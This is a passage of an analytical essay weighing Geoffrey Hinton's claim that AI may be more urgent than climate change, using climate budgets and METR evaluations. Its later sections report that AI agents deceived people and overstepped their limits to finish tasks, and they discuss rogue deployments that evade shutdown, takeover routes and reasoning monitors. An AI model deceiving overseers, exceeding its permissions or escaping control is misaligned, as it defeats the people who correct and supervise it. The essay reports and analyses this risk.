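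Ng had promised to talk to people who disagreed with him, and he talked to Hinton that same month. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they agreed that AI researchers should try to reach the kind of consensus that climate scientists have on global warming. Hinton said that as long as researchers hold diverse opinions, others can "cherry-pick" the ones that suit them. They thought a good place to begin was whether chatbots understand what they are saying. (The article also has Hinton supporting the pause letter, which he had told CNN he did not sign.)

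A month after speaking to Reuters, Hinton accepted that AI researchers did not yet agree on what the main threats were or how urgent they were, a point his comparison with climate change had left out. Climate scientists agreed that humans are warming the planet before governments settled on net zero, the point at which removals of carbon dioxide balance human emissions, but AI experts had not agreed on the problem or a solution.

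Hinton's fellow winners of the 2018 Turing Award were divided. Bengio told O'Brien he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, while LeCun dismissed the fear of a takeover. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI risks, short-term and long* that he and Hinton, who were not known for getting along, had come to agree that the risk was serious. In October, Ng still called talk of extinction vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

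Disagreement among experts makes Hinton's claim harder to act on, but does not refute it, because he said only that AI "might" end up being more urgent. Nearly all climate scientists would give a minister much the same account of what is happening, whereas AI researchers in 2023 could have given answers ranging from Ng's to Hinton's.

### Climate sceptics and climate writers

*What is The Bigger Threat to Humanity*, a post on the American conservative blog Legal Insurrection, used the Reuters story to deny that fossil fuels have much effect on temperatures, despite overwhelming scientific evidence that they do. It was less dismissive of the concern about AI, saying only that it was hard to tell how much of it was real.

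Others accept climate change but rank AI above it as a threat. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* argued in September 2026 that a one in twenty chance of losing everybody soon is worse than losing many people over decades. Headline writers had credited Hinton with this argument about severity in 2023. It depends on how far one trusts the odds. The column cites a 25 per cent estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that things go "really, really badly", then compares it with the chance that nobody is alive in 2040, although these are different outcomes.

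No climate scientist seems to have answered Hinton's comparison directly. Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming, has discussed both risks without mentioning Hinton. His 2019 book *Falter* treated AI as an existential threat alongside climate change, as Scientific American noted, and he told The Christian Century that the questions about AI felt much like those about the climate 30 years before. In the same interview he said that if the world takes 50 years to switch to sun and wind, "by then the planet will be broken". His remark concerns the time needed to apply a known remedy, which most of Hinton's critics overlooked.

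In an early 2024 essay republished by ZNetwork, McKibben argued that renewable energy could not grow fast enough to meet AI's demand for electricity, and that a rational world facing an emergency would "put off scaling AI for now". He thought people already had the tools to deal with climate change, but he also wrote that "nothing will solve it", whereas Hinton had said that things would eventually be okay. Putting off larger AI systems would save power and leave more time to work out how to control them, so McKibben's proposal doesn't require anyone to rank the two dangers.

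In 2023 the writer Naomi Klein listed the idea that AI will solve the climate crisis as the first of the industry's "hallucinations", in a passage that P2P Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces. In a 2026 interview for the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, she said that data centres had helped the fossil fuel industry survive just as solar power was becoming cheaper than gas. "We actually know the things we need to do," she said of the climate, but she thought the world could not both do them and cover itself in data centres.

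Klein was not answering Hinton, but she agrees with him that the remedy for climate change is known and reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that if AI is using up the means of applying that remedy, the world can't postpone action on climate change while it deals with AI. However, she objects to building ever larger systems, while Hinton had asked for more research into controlling them, which needs far less electricity.

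## What the evidence says about each premise

Hinton told Reuters that if people stop burning carbon, "eventually things will be okay". Climate science supports his view that stopping would help, but "okay" is too strong.

### Net zero halts warming without reversing it

Most of the heat that carbon dioxide traps goes into the oceans, which take centuries to warm through. If people held the amount of carbon dioxide in the air steady, the surface would keep warming while the deep ocean caught up. At net zero the amount falls instead, because plants, soils and seawater go on absorbing the gas after people stop adding to it. They now absorb 49 per cent of human emissions, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The cooling from this fall roughly cancels the ocean's delayed warming, so the temperature levels off. The Intergovernmental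 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, judged in 2021 that any further change over the following decades would probably be less than 0.3 °C either way.

However, the temperature levels off near its peak and stays there for centuries. Seas keep rising as deep water warms and expands and ice sheets melt. The IPCC expects 2 to 3 metres of rise over the next 2,000 years if warming stops at 1.5 °C, and 2 to 6 metres if it stops at 2 °C. Some losses, such as extinctions, are permanent. In 2018 the IPCC projected that more than 99 per cent of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 2 °C. If Hinton meant that things would stop getting worse, the evidence supports him on temperature but not on sea level.

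Burning carbon is also most of the problem, but not all of it. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects that people will emit 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, including 38.2 billion from fossil fuels and cement. The rest comes from changes in land use such as deforestation. Some emissions are very hard to eliminate, so net zero also requires removing carbon dioxide from the air. New forests already remove a good deal, though less than deforestation adds. The remedy is known in the sense that experts agree on it, but the newer removal methods barely exist yet. Together they offset less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions.

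### What delay costs

Warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's central estimate is about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. At a round 40 billion tonnes a year, ten years' delay in cutting emissions adds 400 billion tonnes, and the extra warming is:

400 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45 °C = 0.18 °C

About ten years of carbon dioxide emissions at the 2026 rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year would add 0.19 °C of warming, more than a third of the difference between 1.5 °C and 2 °C. Each year of delay in cutting emissions adds about 0.02 °C that will last for centuries.

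Scientists can use the same relationship to work out how much more people can emit before warming passes a given limit. For an even chance of staying below 2 °C, CSIRO gives a remaining budget of 1,035 billion tonnes, or 24 years of emissions at the present rate. For 1.7 °C it is 510 billion tonnes (12 years), and for 1.5 °C it is 150 billion tonnes (less than four years).

Nobody can cut emissions to zero overnight, so a gradual decline is a fairer test. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, they would average half their present level, so the decline could last twice as long as the budget does at today's rate. For 2 °C, that means about 48 years if the decline starts now. Each year of waiting at the present rate takes two years off that, so waiting ten years would leave only 28. The 50-year switch to solar and wind power that McKibben warned about would slightly overshoot 2 °C even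 if emissions began falling tomorrow.

These calculations are rough, but they cover something Hinton's argument leaves out, which is how long a remedy takes to apply. The world needs nearly all the time it has left to carry out the known remedy for climate change, so that work can't wait while people look for a way to control AI.

People have slowly begun to apply the remedy. The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, though Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. The conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz contributed a lot to the projected fall by cutting oil use. Peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia have still pushed total emissions to a record.

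Over the longer term, growth in total emissions has slowed, from 1.7 per cent a year in the previous decade to 0.3 per cent a year in the past decade. CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew while significantly cutting their fossil emissions. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Corinne Le Quéré, who led that analysis, thinks faster growth in these technologies could reverse the rise in emissions within a few years.

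Governments' policies still fall far short of what the remedy requires. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected about 2.8 °C of warming this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 °C if countries fully carried out their pledges.

### How soon a takeover could come

Researchers can measure how fast AI is gaining some of the abilities it would need for a takeover, though not how close a takeover is. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour time horizon completes tasks that take a skilled person an hour about half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on the nonprofit's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025,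 and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

At that rate, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a person's working year, in about 22 months, after a little over six more doublings. That would be in the autumn of 2028. Hinton's guess in October that people have "a couple of years to adapt" is therefore plausible if the trend holds and if software tasks are a good guide to other tasks.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most real work. Its human completion times are also closer to what a new hire would need than to what an experienced employee who knows the project would need. An eight-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a day of a professional's work.

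The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the present pace an error that large shifts the date when AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

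Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raised a more serious problem by comparing extrapolations of METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed the same size, OpenAI's horizon would lag the extrapolation by only about 18 months, or five doublings. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, superintelligence could be much further off than METR's chart suggests.

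AI also does worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review article on METR's update. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their test designs have improved, though, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models.

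In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), who are starting a research organisation on how society adapts to AI, base their case largely on a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating its own research, but they argue that people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society.

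That argument applies better to hospitals and offices than to a takeover. A hospital has to decide to adopt AI, which may take years. An AI that escaped its developers' control would not need every institution to adopt it, and might need access to only a few computer systems that people already rely on. It would still have to turn that access into lasting control of factories, power stations and armies, and human institutions could slow or stop it as it tried. Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to expect more time between superintelligence and a takeover, but not necessarily more time before superintelligence.

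The intelligence explosion that Hinton warned about in September would shorten the time on both counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

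The most direct evidence about losing control comes from METR's study of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

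A rogue deployment is still far from a takeover. METR found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. These findings support Hinton's worry that people can't rely on AI to respect limits. They don't yet show that AI will seek control for its own sake, although he could answer that it doesn't have to, since control is useful for almost any task.

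### Safety that depends on AI's limits

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

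This finding is reassuring about the risk in 2026, but not about remedies. Effective safeguards would keep working as AI systems became more capable, whereas any protection that comes from weak capabilities will be lost as developers improve their systems, which they are doing every few months. If weak capabilities are keeping the risk low, the finding supports Hinton's premise that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe.

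It also means that people need to know the limits of AI's abilities, which are getting harder to determine. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) reported that the tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had again found the risk of catastrophe from that summer's models low, but had also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

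Developers have partial remedies. Today's best models work through hard problems in written language, so people and other programs can check the reasoning for signs of trouble. METR thought this was likely to work for the models it studied, but it depends on current designs and would no longer be possible if future models reasoned without words.

Kapoor and colleagues question whether it makes sense to look for a single remedy. They favour a broad set of defences, of which making AI safe is only one, and consider societal resilience the most neglected. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a method that made one company's AI safe would not be enough.

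Resilience doesn't meet the definition of a known remedy, because experts do not agree that it would remove the danger of a takeover. A society with well-defended computer networks might still lose to an AI much smarter than its defenders. But resilience does change which work is urgent, because much of it could begin now, while Hinton's argument treats the danger as one that people must first learn how to remove. If resilience also slowed a takeover, it would give researchers more time to find the remedy he wants.

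### Whether the two problems are separate

Ranking AI and climate change by urgency assumes that work on one leaves the other largely unaffected. The critics who pointed to AI's energy use doubted this, and the International Energy Agency's figures show how large the effect is. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is a little under 2 per cent of world demand. The agency expects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, or around 3 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the expected increase.

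Generating the extra 515 terawatt-hours at roughly today's world average of 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour would emit about 0.23 billion tonnes a year, around 0.5 per cent of total emissions. Over ten years it would add about 0.001 °C of warming, compared with 0.19 °C from everything people emit. Running data centres entirely on coal would roughly double the added warming, which would still be small. AI's electricity use is a reason to care how companies power data centres, but on these numbers it hardly changes how urgent climate change is.

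Klein's argument that AI uses up the means of cutting emissions is harder to dismiss. The agency says that delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment are already holding back data centres, and that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can support. Wind and solar farms need grid connections and transformers too. A data centre that connects ahead of a wind farm delays cuts in emissions, and the data centre's own emissions figures don't include the effect of that delay. Building fewer data centres would then help with climate change and also slow the development of more powerful AI.

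Hinton told PBS that AI would help with solar cells and climate science. If AI sped up the switch from fossil fuels enough, climate change would become less urgent, because people could start the switch later and still finish it on time.

His examples do little to support that. A better understanding of the climate mostly helps people find a remedy, which they have already done. More efficient solar cells would help more by making clean power cheaper, but factories would still have to make them and grids would have to connect them. Kapoor and colleagues expect practical obstacles like these to slow AI's effects everywhere.

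The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that wide use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by an amount equal to about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2035. That cut would be far larger than the emissions from data centres, but the agency saw no momentum that would ensure it happened. Because the estimate covers applications that already exist, most of this benefit doesn't require AI that is smarter than people.

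Superintelligence might do far more for the climate than today's AI, but people could count on its help only if they had first learned how to stop it from taking control. Hinton says nobody knows how to do that, so even someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 has reason not to delay climate action.
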